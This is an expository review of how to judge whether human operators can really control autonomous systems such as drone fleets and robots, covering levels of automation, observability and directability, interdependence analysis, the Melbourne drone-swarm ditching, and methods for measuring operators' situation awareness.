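# Criteria for evaluating whether humans can control autonomous systems

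## What it takes for a person to control an autonomous system

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses some of its own actions towards a goal, without a command for each one. Examples include cars that drive themselves for part of a journey and many unmanned vehicles (aircraft, ground vehicles and vessels with no crew aboard). The operator is the person responsible for supervising and directing the system while it runs. Armed forces, regulators and researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with technical systems) have all tried to say what must be true for the operator to really be in control.

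Most accounts of what a person needs to control an autonomous system start from supervisory control, in which the operator sets goals, monitors and intervenes but does not steer continuously. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), an early work on the idea, reviewed how people could direct remote vehicles and mechanical arms under water when a computer on the machine handled part of the work. The operator repeatedly sets a goal, monitors progress, notices deviations, intervenes and checks the result. The last step is easy to forget, but without it the operator does not know whether a command arrived.

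For example, one operator might supervise four drones searching for a missing walker in hilly country. Each drone plots its own path within a strip assigned by the operator, and all four fly to and from the search area through the same valley. Partway through the search, the wind changes and gusts in the valley become too strong for the drones to use that route. The operator must notice this, work out which drones it affects, decide whether to hold, reroute or recall each one, send the commands, and check that the drones have carried them out. The operator must do all this while the drones still have enough battery charge for more than one of these options.

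### Two meanings of controllability

In control engineering, a system is controllable if, for any starting state and any chosen state, some input takes it from the first to the second in finite time. A state is a list of numbers that describes the system, such as its position and velocity. The definition does not refer to a person. The standard test for a linear system x′ = Ax + Bu, with n state variables x and inputs u, is whether the matrix [B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] has rank n. A drone moving along a line, with position and velocity as its state and acceleration as its input, passes because its matrix has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) and therefore rank 2, which equals the number of state variables.

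That definition requires only that the input exists, so a system can meet it even if nobody finds the input in time. The simple test also does not limit the size of the input, whereas a real drone has a top airspeed and cannot hold its position in a wind faster than that.

Ergonomics has its own definition of control. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026), a paper on remotely driven road vehicles, sets it beside the previous definition. The ergonomic definition, taken from an ISO standard, requires that users keep control of the interface and of the speed and sequence of their interactions with it. This definition includes a person but covers only their use of the interface. To control a machine in a changing environment, the operator must also notice what has changed, understand what it means and decide in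 time.

The four drones can pass the engineers' test but fail this fuller one. When the wind turns, every drone still has a working radio link and enough thrust and battery to detour through the next valley, so some set of commands would bring all four home. But the operator is studying one drone's camera picture, which shows something that might be a jacket. The wind reading is in a corner of another window. A second drone has slowed down against the headwind, but on the map it appears to be searching carefully. By the time the operator puts these facts together, the drones no longer have enough battery for the detour, even though no component has failed.

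*Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (Australian Transport Safety Bureau, 2025) investigates a planned light show by 500 drones over Melbourne's Victoria Harbour on 14 July 2023. The manufacturer's wind limit was 15.6 knots. The crew's last readings before launch, taken at ground level, were 12 to 14 knots, and the pilot remarked that nobody had tested for gusts at the height of the show. After launch, the ground control computer displayed the wind acting on the aircraft, but the pilot did not know it had this function, and the software had no alert for an excessive reading.

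The pilot gave the launch command at 18:30:15. Fifteen seconds after the first aircraft took off, the computer showed errors on 45 of them, and over the next half minute another 78 drifted out of position. The pilot saw the trouble on the screen and in the sky. At 18:31:11 the swarm nevertheless began its programmed move out over the water, where the wind was more than twice the limit. The pilot's first command to hold position, 32 seconds later, had no effect because no aircraft had been selected to receive it. A second command five seconds later reached every aircraft still connected. Within about a minute, the computer had lost contact with almost 400 of them, and 427 ended up in the harbour.

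The failure was partly technical. Above the wind limit, the aircraft could not hold their positions, so control in the engineers' sense was also being lost. But the swarm still accepted commands while the pilot lacked the one fact that explained the problem, and the best time to act on that fact was before the move over the water. ATSB also found that the pilot had not used all the available means of gathering wind information before launch and had an unusually high workload (the demand a task places on a person's mental and physical capacity).

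### Levels of automation and the dispute over them

The first systematic attempts to describe the relation between people and machines divided the work between them. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts published a list of what each does better. He listed people as better at improvising and exercising judgment, and machines as better at responding quickly and applying force smoothly. By the 1970s it was common to take the cruder view that a system was either automated or not, and Sheridan and Verplank proposed ten levels of automation to replace it.

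At the bottom of their scale, the person does the whole job. Slightly higher, the computer offers options, and higher still it recommends one. At level 5 the computer acts if the person approves. At level 6 it acts unless the person stops it in the time allowed, and at level 7 it acts and reports afterwards. At level 10 the computer decides everything, including whether to tell the person anything. In the drone case, a level 5 system would propose the detour round the next valley and wait for approval, while a level 6 system would announce the detour and fly it unless the operator objected. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) later applied the scale separately to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The paper offered the result as an objective basis for deciding what to automate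 and how far.

A level specifies who acts, but not whether the human and the system can work together. For example, two level 6 systems could give the operator of the four drones the same right to object to a new path. If one sounds an alert, displays the wind in the valley and draws the path on the map, while the other only adds a line to a log, the operator is likely to use that right only with the first. The same problem arises at level 5, even though the operator formally authorises every action. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes a United States delegation to an international expert group on autonomous weapons, which argued that an operator "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve recommended strikes exercises little or no judgment.

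Critics also doubt that levels of automation predict how people will perform. The main evidence that they do comes from *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch et al., 2013), which pooled 18 experiments. According to Johnson (2025), it found that more automation improves routine performance and lowers workload, but harms recovery from failures and weakens situation awareness (perceiving what matters, understanding it and anticipating what comes next).

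Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* reports that only four of those 18 experiments included anyone other than students. It compares these four with Jamieson and Skraaning's own experiment, which tested licensed nuclear plant operators in a full simulator. For routine performance of the main task, the rank correlations with degree of automation, on a scale from −1 to 1, were −0.816, 0, 0, 0 and 1 across the five experiments. In the simulator experiment, situation awareness rose with automation, although the trade-off predicts that it should fall.

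With only five studies, the zeros deserve some caution. The method ranks outcomes as different only when the difference is statistically significant, so a small experiment can easily produce a zero. The results do not rule out an effect of levels on experts at work, but they provide little evidence that the pattern found with students applies to experts.

Practitioners have also had mixed experience with levels of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a US Federal Aviation Administration working group, which found that several airlines had started with rigidly defined levels and later dropped them. Pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and flight management computer on and off in many combinations, which do not fit on a single scale. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone present found the levels useful, and nobody answered yes.

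Defenders of levels of automation have replied to the criticisms in several ways. Sheridan explains in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that the levels were a counter to the all-or-nothing view of automation and were never intended in the 1978 report as guidance for design. David Kaber, who opened a journal debate on the subject, concedes many of the criticisms but argues that levels are convenient, that designers have nothing better, and that finer descriptions would improve the predictions. He also points out that SAE, the automotive engineers' society, based its classification of driving automation on levels. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argues that the trade-off model can address some of the concerns about usefulness in design.

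Jamieson and Skraaning reply that one may reject a poor theory without having a replacement. That seems right about prediction, but it does not answer Sheridan's point, and levels remain a useful shorthand for who has the authority to act. The trade-off is also a useful warning, even where its size is uncertain. Mica Endsley's *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) describes an "automation conundrum" in which, as a system becomes more autonomous and reliable, its operator becomes less aware of the situation and less likely to be able to take over when needed. If that holds, evaluators cannot establish that the operator is in control from either a level or a good reliability record. They need to examine how the person and the machine interact.

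### Criteria for working together

*How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) argues that many automated systems perform adequately only because the people around them are resourceful enough to make up for machines that give them too little information. When this arrangement fails, investigators blame human error. The paper proposes building two properties into these systems from the start.

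Observability is how well the operator can see what the system is doing, and why, relative to the task. For example, a drone's coordinates are little use to an operator who cannot tell from them whether the drone is ahead of or behind the search plan. (Control engineers use the word more narrowly, for whether one can calculate a system's state from its outputs.) Directability is how easily the operator can stop, redirect or re-prioritise the system. Christoffersen and Woods wanted operators to be able to do this fluently. A drone has poor directability if the operator can redirect it only by cancelling its mission and typing in a new one.

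Two years later Gary Klein and colleagues, Woods among them, widened the list to ten challenges for making automation a "team player". They drew on research into joint activity, in which one party's actions depend on another's over time. The challenges included agreeing to work together, having adequate models of one another, being mutually predictable and directable, revealing status and intentions, interpreting signals, negotiating goals, managing attention and limiting the effort spent on coordination. Some of these are difficult for a machine, such as negotiating a goal, which is much harder than accepting a new one.

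*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) reduced the list to three requirements that engineers could build against. It kept observability and directability and added predictability, which is how well the operator can tell what the system will do next. Christoffersen and Woods had already counted the machine's next action as part of observability, and mutual predictability was the third of the ten challenges. Listing predictability separately is still useful, because a display can show the present state very well without showing what the system will do next. The drone operator may see exactly where each aircraft is and have no idea whether it will turn back or press on when it meets the wind.

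Johnson and colleagues apply all three requirements to the machine as well, which must be able to observe, predict and direct the person, if only by giving a warning. They illustrate the requirements with an earlier field study of scientists who worked with a robot in a desert. The scientists could not watch the robot carry out their commands, some of its decisions puzzled them, and they could not overrule it because only the robot controlled certain actions. Better pictures would have let the scientists watch the robot, but they still could not have overruled it.

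McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues (2018) at MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, thought that there was plenty of such guidance but that developers rarely used it. Their *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* sorts the published research into ten themes. Human-machine teaming means that people and machines coordinate their actions to pursue a shared goal. The themes include observability, predictability and directability, as well as two criteria that the shorter lists had not treated separately.

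Adaptability is how well the operator and the system together recognise and handle an unexpected change. Under the guide, the system should have more than one way to detect the unexpected and to change course or suggest a change. For the four drones, this means having another workable plan if a valley is closed. Calibrated trust is trust that matches the system's reliability in the current situation. An operator with calibrated trust leaves the drones alone in calm air and watches them closely in gusts. To make that possible, McDermott and colleagues want the system to show its sources of information, its limits and its uncertainty.

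The other five themes are directing the operator's attention, exploring possible solutions, keeping common ground (shared beliefs, assumptions and intentions), presenting information clearly, and the design process itself. The first applies directly to Melbourne, where the wind speed was on the screen but nothing drew the pilot's attention to it. The guide also still includes levels of autonomy. Under directability, people must be able to switch between these levels, stop a process, change course and take manual control, on the grounds that humans are ultimately accountable for how the system performs.

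### The standards bodies' version

ISO and IEC, which write international technical standards, published the technical specification TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems*, in April 2024. It is for any organisation that develops or uses AI systems, at every stage of a system's life. It covers how a controller observes and changes a system's state, how control passes from one controller to another, what that transfer requires, how to deal with uncertainty during it, and how to verify and validate all of this.

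On this account, an AI system is controllable if it can represent its states to a controller in a way that lets the controller control it, and if it can accept and carry out the controller's instructions, which then change its state. These conditions look much like observability and directability. The one large difference is that the controller may be an authorised human "or another external agent", so a system controlled only by another computer could qualify. ISO/IEC accurately call controllability a technical prerequisite of human oversight, since it makes oversight possible but does not ensure that it happens.

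The Melbourne swarm is hard to classify under this definition. Before the connections dropped, the computer displayed the wind speed and the aircraft accepted the command to hold, which satisfies both conditions if they are read generously. Under a stricter reading, the swarm fails the first condition, because a pilot can hardly use a figure to control the aircraft without knowing it is there. What happened after the connections dropped fits the specification's definition of an "out of control state", an unsafe state in which the system cannot receive or execute feasible instructions. The specification lists a communication interruption among the causes.

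| Framework | What it includes | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank, 1978 | Who chooses, approves and carries out an action, and when the person learns of it | Whether the person notices, understands and can work with the machine |
| Christoffersen and Woods, 2002 | Observability, including the machine's next action; directability | Adaptability and calibrated trust as criteria in their own right |
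| Klein and colleagues, 2004 | Ten challenges, among them mutual predictability, directability, attention and the costs of coordination | A separate challenge for calibrated trust or for adapting to the unexpected |
| Johnson and colleagues, 2014 | Observability, predictability and directability, in both directions | Calibrated trust and adaptability as separate requirements; direct treatment of the costs of joint activity |
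| McDermott and colleagues at MITRE, 2018 | The same three, plus adaptability, calibrated trust and five further themes | A theme for the time and cost of taking back control |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200, 2024 | Observable states, executable instructions, transfer of control and its cost, verification and validation | Any requirement that the controller be a person; calibrated trust as a condition |

Johnson and colleagues warn that too much information can be as big a problem as too little, and they set designers the goal of sufficient observability, predictability and directability. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the longer rows as better or to score a system by how much it offers. An operator receiving continuous wind data from four drones might well miss the one reading that means the valley must be closed. How much is sufficient depends on what the person and the machine need from each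 other in a given task, which Johnson and colleagues determine through interdependence analysis.

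## Working out what the operator must see and steer

An evaluator cannot check a requirement such as "the system shall be observable", because it does not specify who must see what, or when. Johnson and colleagues developed interdependence analysis, part of their Coactive Design method, which uses a table to turn such phrases into checkable requirements. Each row lists one thing that somebody must be able to do for the job to succeed. The columns show which team members, human or machine, can do it and which can help.

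### Filling in the table

The analyst breaks the work into tasks and subtasks, then lists the capacities each subtask requires. A capacity is anything a person or machine needs to do the subtask competently alone, including knowledge, skills and resources such as time or battery charge. The analyst then lists the possible divisions of labour. In each, one party performs the subtask and the others support it, so a robot and its operator give at least two arrangements to compare.

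The analyst then rates each performer and supporter by colour. A green performer can do the job alone, a yellow one can do it alone but not with complete reliability, an orange one can contribute but needs help, and a red one cannot do it at all. For a supporter, green means that their help makes the work more efficient, yellow that it makes the work more reliable, orange that it is indispensable, and red that they cannot help. An orange rating for a supporter therefore marks a hard dependency, which the design has to accommodate. Yellow and green ratings mark soft dependencies, which designers may accommodate if the benefit is worth the effort.

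The last step is to work out the requirements. Johnson and colleagues illustrate it with a robot from earlier research by Terrence Fong, which could steer round obstacles but could not always tell whether it could drive through one. Its operator could help with that judgment, but only if the operator could see the obstacle (observability), the robot asked before it went on (predictability), and the answer changed what the robot did (directability). Fong met all three requirements with a handheld computer that displayed a picture of the obstacle and a yes-or-no question. If no answer came in time, the robot decided for itself.

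A solution may create new dependencies. A blind person who gets a guide dog has a way to navigate, but now needs a way to tell the dog where to go. Johnson and colleagues therefore want designers to revisit the table after every change.

### The four drones, row by row

The table below applies the method to the four search drones when wind makes their valley impassable. In this example, each drone can measure the wind only where it is flying and has data on only its own route and battery charge.

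| Required capacity | Drone performs / operator supports | Operator performs / drones support | What the design must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the wind change in the valley | Yellow / yellow | Orange / orange | Wind readings reach the operator with their place and time; a drone raises an alert when gusts approach its limit |
| Judge the risk of using the valley | Orange / orange | Yellow / yellow | The operator sees each drone's charge and the charge each route needs, and can close the valley to all four with one command |
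| Replan the routes | Green / green | Yellow / yellow | Optional: the operator sees a new route before the drone flies it and can suggest another |
| Confirm that all four have changed route | Orange / orange | Orange / orange | Each drone reports the route it is flying; a drone that does not report appears as unconfirmed |

A drone has data on its own wind limit but not on how long the gusts will last or how urgent the search has become, so it cannot assess the risk without the operator. It can compute a detour in seconds without help, so the operator's input only saves time. The last row is orange throughout because no drone has information about what the other three are doing, and the operator has only what the drones report.

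The last row might yield this requirement: within ten seconds of a command to change route, the system shall display whether each drone is flying the new route and shall alert the operator to any that is not. Ten seconds is only an illustration. Designers would have to derive the figure from the time the nearest drone needs to reach the valley, minus the time needed to send a second command and have the drone obey it.

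Evaluators could test the requirement in a simulator by making a different drone miss the command in each run, without warning the operator. They would record how soon the alert appeared and whether the operator named the right drone and redirected it before it reached the valley. A display that reads "command sent" would fail. This row is meant to catch failures like the Melbourne pilot's first command to hold position, which reached no aircraft.

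### What the DARPA competitions can show

Johnson's team, at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), used Coactive Design to prepare for the 2013 Virtual Robotics Challenge. DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran it as the software stage of a competition to develop robots for disaster relief. Teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot in three tasks:

- walking through mud, over hills and through debris
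- picking up a hose, attaching it to a spigot and turning on a valve
- getting into a car, driving it past obstacles and getting out again

Each team attempted five versions of each task, with 30 minutes per attempt and no advance knowledge of the details. DARPA imposed a network delay of at least half a second. It also counted data use in the ranking, which it said was to encourage autonomous solutions.

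IHMC accepted the penalty for sending more data so that the operator could take part in the work. The analysis helped the team decide where the operator's involvement was worthwhile. With a half-second delay, an operator can do little to help a robot keep its balance, so the team worked hard to make its walking software reliable. A person can easily recognise the hose, so the team wrote no software for that. Instead, the operator dragged a virtual hose over the real one in the robot's camera picture to give the robot the hose's position.

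To position the robot's hands, the operator moved a virtual arm that turned red if the real arm could not reach the chosen position. In the five hose runs, 99 per cent of arm commands went through this virtual arm. The team still kept the older method of controlling each joint separately, and three of the five runs would have failed without it.

The team also tried to automate grasping and lifting the hose by replaying a recorded successful sequence. This failed repeatedly. The robot could not verify its grasp, and the playback gave the operator no chance to do so. A second version played one step at a time and displayed the next action, but any error still meant starting again with a new recording. In the final version, the operator could change, repeat or skip a step. The team ran 50 such scripts in the competition, half of them without intervention. Eight did not achieve their purpose,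 and the team recovered from all eight.

IHMC came first of 26 teams with 52 of 60 possible points, ahead of Worcester Polytechnic Institute with 39 and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with 34. Its data penalty was small, as it scored 95 on the bandwidth measure and the best team scored 99.

The margin is wide, but it does not show how much the method contributed. The teams differed in their software, staff and experience, and no team entered the same robot software both with and without the analysis. IHMC's walking software may explain part of the lead. Its robot fell 12 times, as often as Worcester's, which suggests that walking was not the whole difference. However, a robot that gets further also has more chances to fall. Johnson and colleagues, who were reporting on their own method, acknowledge that a creative designer could have invented the same tools without it.

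The three versions of the script are better evidence on this point than the ranking, because the team, the robot and the task stayed the same while the operator's role grew. However, Johnson and colleagues give success figures only for the last version.

The 2015 finals are also hard to interpret. Zach (2016), in *Unmanned Tactical Autonomous Control and Collaboration Coactive Design*, reports that IHMC came second of 24 teams, tied with the winner on points but slower. Zach attributes the winner's advantage to clever ways around the constraints of walking on two legs. If so, the design of the robot's body decided first place, and the result is weak evidence of how well either team had divided the work between robot and operator.

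### Marine fire teams

Zach, a Marine Corps captain, was testing whether the method suited a Marine Corps research programme on teams of Marines and robots. Johnson's table compared one robot with one person. Zach expanded it to cover a Marine, an unmanned aircraft and an unmanned ground vehicle, with each as performer in turn, and added grey to mark combinations that made no sense. For the task of keeping the aircraft clear of other air traffic, Zach greyed out seven of the nine cells, which left only the aircraft as performer and the Marine as supporter.

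Some of the most useful rows deal with scouting the ground ahead. The aircraft can plan its own sweep of an area, but a Marine has to decide which ground matters. The Marine cannot tell how long an area will take to scan, and moving its boundary a few millimetres on a tablet could add three hours of scanning and a stop to refuel. Zach therefore required a map that updates the flight time and scan path while the Marine adjusts the area.

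By the following year the programme was considering a robot to replace one member of a four-person fire team. Wilcox and Chenoweth (2017), in *Unmanned Tactical Autonomous Control and Collaboration (UTACC) Immediate Actions*, analysed how such a team would react on meeting an enemy. They assumed the robot's abilities, including sensors for smell and vibration, to learn which future capabilities would be worth developing. Their ratings can therefore guide design but don't measure how an actual robot would perform.

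Wilcox and Chenoweth's tables show how much a rating depends on the time available. When the team meets an enemy by chance, its members can see where a colleague is aiming and ask for confirmation. In an ambush there is no time for this, so they removed the support from the same rows. They had already rated the robot as less than fully reliable at recognising an enemy by sound or posture, so an ambush leaves it without backup at a task it may get wrong. Similarly, in the first row of the drone table, the drones' yellow rating turns red once all four have passed through the valley, because none can then measure the wind there.

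Kulisz and Sharp (2017), in *Unmanned Tactical Autonomous Control and Collaboration (UTACC) Human-Machine Integration Measures of Performance*, turned the programme's communication requirements into measurements. They noted that a pass-or-fail entry such as "relays information to the team leader" does not record the distance at which the robot succeeded, so they added quantities under each such entry, such as the percentage of messages received correctly at the first attempt and the time taken. They also warned that a person may hear the robot but misunderstand it, or hear the wrong information. For the same reason, the drone test above records both whether the alert appeared and whether the operator can name the right drone.

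### MITRE's interviews

McDermott and colleagues at MITRE start from the experience of people who do the job, rather than from an analysis of the task as Johnson and colleagues do. The MITRE guide calls for interviews of about 90 minutes with at least three to five experts in each role, so a system for a pilot, a co-pilot and a mission manager needs at least nine experts. The experts may never have used an autonomous system, so the interviewer first describes the planned one and then asks about real incidents, such as a time when the expert had to improvise or could not tell what a system was doing.

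The analysts next sort the interview notes by the guide's ten themes, assigning each statement to no more than two or three. They can then take a general requirement from the guide and use the interviews to make it specific. For an autonomous telescope, the general requirement that operators can redirect the machine's tasks became two specific ones: the operator must be able to change the scan pattern, and to intervene if the telescope starts to close its dome. Alternatively, the analysts can group similar statements and write a requirement from each group.

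Interviews can reveal things that engineers would not think to put in a table. The guide suggests asking about conditions in which a system tends to give unreliable information, such as a canyon where communications fail. An experienced drone pilot might well answer with a story about wind in a valley. However, interviews favour what people remember and mention. When time is short, the guide allows analysts to write requirements only for the themes with the most coded statements, which may exclude a rare but serious danger that produced very few.

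Once a system exists, MITRE uses a heuristic evaluation, in which users rate the system high, medium or low on each theme and describe its strengths and gaps. In a 2017 trial on Advanced IMPACT, a prototype for commanding unmanned vehicles, operators could see how far the software had got in planning a mission, but some missions started automatically without a visible reason. Operators could pause or cancel a mission quickly, but needed an easier way to move vehicles between missions. The system rerouted vehicles around newly restricted airspace, but a vehicle with a failed sensor carried on until an operator noticed.

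The descriptions are more useful than the ratings because the form does not define high, medium or low. In the trial, written answers became shorter and less useful as the questionnaire went on, and McDermott and colleagues now recommend asking the questions aloud. Although the trial produced findings on directability, the guide's printed form has no questions on it, so anyone who uses the form should add some.

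### Unforeseen dependencies and disagreeing raters

Both methods work from what somebody already knows or can imagine. For their tables, Wilcox and Chenoweth assume in a footnote that the team has some way of locating its members, such as GPS. Kulisz and Sharp report that in a field test of the programme's software, GPS errors repeatedly moved the robot out of position, because the software calculated its movements correctly but from the wrong location. They argue that testers should not count this against the software, which is reasonable when the aim is to find the faulty part. But a Marine beside that robot depends on the GPS as much as on the software, and a table with columns only for team members omits it.

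A requirement that looks sensible on its own can also cause trouble. Zach wanted a vehicle to store its take-off point as its default return point, in case the Marine forgot to enter one. In the search example, a drone that lost contact and returned there by its usual route would fly straight back into the closed valley.

Repeating the analysis after each trial will catch some of these problems. Having more than one way to do a task helps with others, even when nobody has predicted the failure. In one of IHMC's driving runs, the car left the road and the jolt moved the robot, so its automatic method of selecting reverse no longer worked. The operator could see what had happened and engaged reverse another way.

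Disagreement between raters is harder to detect because the usual procedures seldom include a check for it. Zach filled in the Marine Corps tables alone, drawing on experience as an infantry officer and advice from Johnson. McDermott and colleagues say that development projects usually lack the time for formal checks of agreement between coders, though a team may need them if its coders differ widely.

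A single disagreement between raters can change the requirements. Suppose two engineers rate the drone table separately and agree on 15 of its 16 colours, differing only on whether a drone replans its route with complete reliability (green) or not quite (yellow). If the correct rating is green, the designers may reasonably let the drones fly new routes that the operator has not seen. If it is yellow, the operator's check is a safeguard, and the optional entry in that row should become a requirement.

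## Measuring whether the operator can see what the system is doing

Once designers have decided what the operator must see, an evaluator must check whether the operator sees it. Military programmes often require a new system to maintain or improve "situational awareness", but *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023) reports that operational testers have no single standard method or metric for it, and that some programmes measure it poorly. One difficulty is that evaluators can treat three different things as observability: what the interface shows, what the operator looks at, and what the operator understands and expects.

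The interface is the easiest part to check. An evaluator can note whether each required item is on the screen, how old the information is and how many steps the operator needs to reach it. This can uncover faults. Frost, Ruff and Behymer, in *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface*, describe a task display for people supervising unmanned vehicles. It contained the essential information, but operators had to open each task to reach critical details, so the redesign moved those details to the top level.

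But an interface can pass such an inspection even if its operator doesn't understand what the system is doing. Suppose the search drones' display shows gusts of 14 metres per second in the valley. One operator never looks at the figure. Another reads it but does not know that the drones' limit is 12. A third knows the limit but expects every drone to stay out of the valley, although a drone has no wind reading from there until it arrives. The display is the same in all three cases, so only a test of the operator can reveal the problem.

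Most tests of operators rely on Endsley's model, which divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving (level 1), understanding (level 2) and predicting what comes next (level 3). For the drones, these might be reading the gust speed, realising that it closes the valley, and predicting which drone will fly into it. Some researchers object that people do not think in such separate steps, but the levels are still useful for sorting questions.

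Evaluators sometimes skip these measurements and infer awareness from how well the mission went, which is risky. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance. An operator who has misread the situation may still get all four drones home because the wind drops, and one who understands it perfectly may lose a drone to a failed motor.

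### Freezing the simulation

The best-studied instrument is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. The evaluator stops a simulation at moments the operator cannot predict, hides the screens, asks questions about the situation, and then resumes the simulation. The evaluator scores the answers for accuracy against the simulator's records or the answers of experts who have full knowledge of the situation. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* explains that the questions should be clear, concern only what matters to the operator's task, and have answers that are plainly right or wrong. An interdependence table is a good source of such questions.

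The answers to many of these questions are lists, so the evaluator needs a rule for scoring partly correct ones. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) used such a rule in a test of six experienced drone pilots who supervised simulated building inspections through a mixed-reality headset. If G is the set of correct items and R is the set the pilot names, the score is |G ∩ R| / |G ∪ R|, the number of items in both sets divided by the number in either.

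The table below applies this rule to the first two questions for the operator of the four search drones. For the third question, it gives the share of drones whose next action the operator predicts correctly. The evaluator froze the simulation just after the wind changed, when drones 2 and 3 were already in the valley and drone 4 was almost due to return.

| Level | Question | Correct answer | Operator's answer | Score |
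|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Present state | Which drones are flying slower than planned? | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 | 2/2 = 1 |
| 2. Meaning | Which drones cannot get home through the valley in this wind? | 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| 3. Next action | With no new command, what will each drone do in the next two minutes? | 1 keeps searching; 2 and 3 turn back; 4 enters the valley | 1 and 4 keep searching; 2 and 3 press on | 1/4 = 0.25 |

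The separate scores are more useful than the average of 0.58, which suggests moderate awareness. They show that this operator has noticed the slow drones but thinks only those drones have a problem, and does not expect drone 4 to fly into the same wind.

The scoring rule discourages guessing, since naming all four drones in reply to the first question would have scored only 0.5. But naming drone 2 alone would also have scored 0.5, even though overlooking a drone in trouble is probably worse than worrying about one that is fine. An evaluator who cares about this difference should report omissions and false alarms separately.

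*Measuring Situation Awareness*, a 2026 review of 14 earlier reviews, found more evidence of validity for SAGAT than for any other instrument. Much of that evidence comes from Endsley's 2021 paper, *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*. Across 152 studies, SAGAT detected theoretically predicted differences in awareness 85.5 per cent of the time. In the 64 studies that used it as intended, with real freezes, enough participants and a separate analysis of each level or question, the figure was 94 per cent.

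These figures are encouraging, but they probably make the technique look better than it is. Endsley was evaluating her own technique, and researchers are less likely to publish a study that finds no difference. There is also little evidence on reliability. One study of nursing students measured Cronbach's alpha, which indicates how consistently a set of questions measures the same thing. It reported values from 0.37 to 0.72, and researchers usually want at least 0.70. A low value may be less worrying here than in a personality test, because an operator can easily know the wind speed without knowing the battery charge.

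The method is limited because nobody can freeze a real drone in flight. Reviewers also disagree about whether the pauses disturb the operator. In Endsley's analysis, 11 studies checked whether the pauses harmed performance or workload, and none found that they did. Other reviewers call the method intrusive and warn that a freeze may change the awareness it is meant to measure. For example, a question about wind in the valley could prompt an operator to check the wind as soon as the screens return. Endsley found no support for a link between SAGAT scores and working memory, although hiding the screens might seem to turn the exercise into a memory test.

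### Asking while the task runs

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) questions the operator without freezing the task. The evaluator asks one question at a time, perhaps posing as a colleague on the radio, and records both the answer and how long it takes. The screens stay visible, and the operator may delay a question until a convenient moment.

In tests of supervisory control, it makes sense to leave the screens visible while the operator answers questions. An operator who doesn't remember drone 3's battery charge but can find it in two seconds is doing reasonably well. Response time is an essential part of the score because an operator who needs 20 seconds has a problem that scoring accuracy alone would miss.

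SPAM results are also hard to interpret. A slow answer may mean that the operator did not know where to look, or only that the operator was busy, and SPAM scores do correlate with workload. Letting operators postpone questions also biases the results, because awareness is then measured mostly at quiet moments, when they are least likely to have lost track. In Endsley's analysis, SPAM detected the predicted difference in only 64 per cent of cases, and six of 15 studies found that the questions harmed performance or raised workload. These figures also come from the inventor of the rival method, but if they hold, SPAM may be the more disruptive of the two, even though it looks less so.

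### Asking operators to rate themselves

Self-ratings are easy to collect, and evaluators can use them after a real mission. The most common is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART). Xu and colleagues used a short version in which pilots rated, from 1 to 7, how much attention the task demanded (D), how much attention they had available (S), and how well they understood what was happening (U). The score is S + U − D, so it can range from −5 to 13.

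People who have missed something usually do not know it, so their ratings of their own awareness can be wrong. *Measuring Situation Awareness* reports that most studies comparing SART with SAGAT or SPAM found no significant correlation. SART does correlate with workload, and self-ratings in general correlate with confidence. In one study that used a questionnaire to record the accuracy of each answer and the person's confidence in it, participants with higher SART scores were more confident and less accurate. Ratings may also depend on the outcome, because people tend to rate their awareness more favourably after a mission that went well.

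In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the average SART score fell from 7.67 with five drones to 6.1 with ten and 4.83 with 15. Some of that fall comes from the formula, which subtracts demand, and the pilots also reported more workload with larger fleets. In the answers they gave during the freezes, scores for naming the buildings where drones were working rose from 0.65 with five drones to 0.80 with 15, while scores for counting the buildings with finished surfaces fell from 0.85 to 0.58.

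Xu and colleagues credit the rise to a live three-dimensional scan on the display, but it may have happened because, with 15 drones spread over five buildings, "all of them" is often close to the right answer. The experiment also had only six pilots and paused each session at three moments fixed in advance, so the results are tentative. Still, one kind of awareness seemed to improve while another got worse, which a single self-rating could not have shown.

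### Following the eyes

An eye tracker records where on the screen the operator looks, for how long and in what order. The evaluator divides the screen into regions and reports the share of gaze that falls in each, the length of fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) and the usual paths between regions. The method records gaze continuously without interrupting the operator.

Peters, Surana and Bertuccelli (2015), in *Eye-Tracking Metrics for Task-Based Supervisory Control*, tracked the gaze of four men who each supervised four or eight simulated unmanned vehicles for ten minutes. When a vehicle reached a target area, the operator had to find an object in its camera picture. During these searches, the two men with complete recordings directed 90 and 78 per cent of their gaze at the picture, and only 4 and 1 per cent at the map, where hazards appeared and disappeared at random.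 Searches accounted for more than two thirds of each recording.

This is much like the drone operator who studies a possible jacket while the wind closes the valley. The study has usable data from only two people, so it cannot establish how often this happens, but it shows how eye tracking can help identify what operators have missed. If nobody has looked at the map for a minute, a hazard that appeared there 30 seconds ago has probably gone unnoticed, unless an alarm sounded. The lost recordings also revealed a problem with the display. The text was so small that the other two men squinted and leaned towards the screen, which prevented the tracker from collecting good data.

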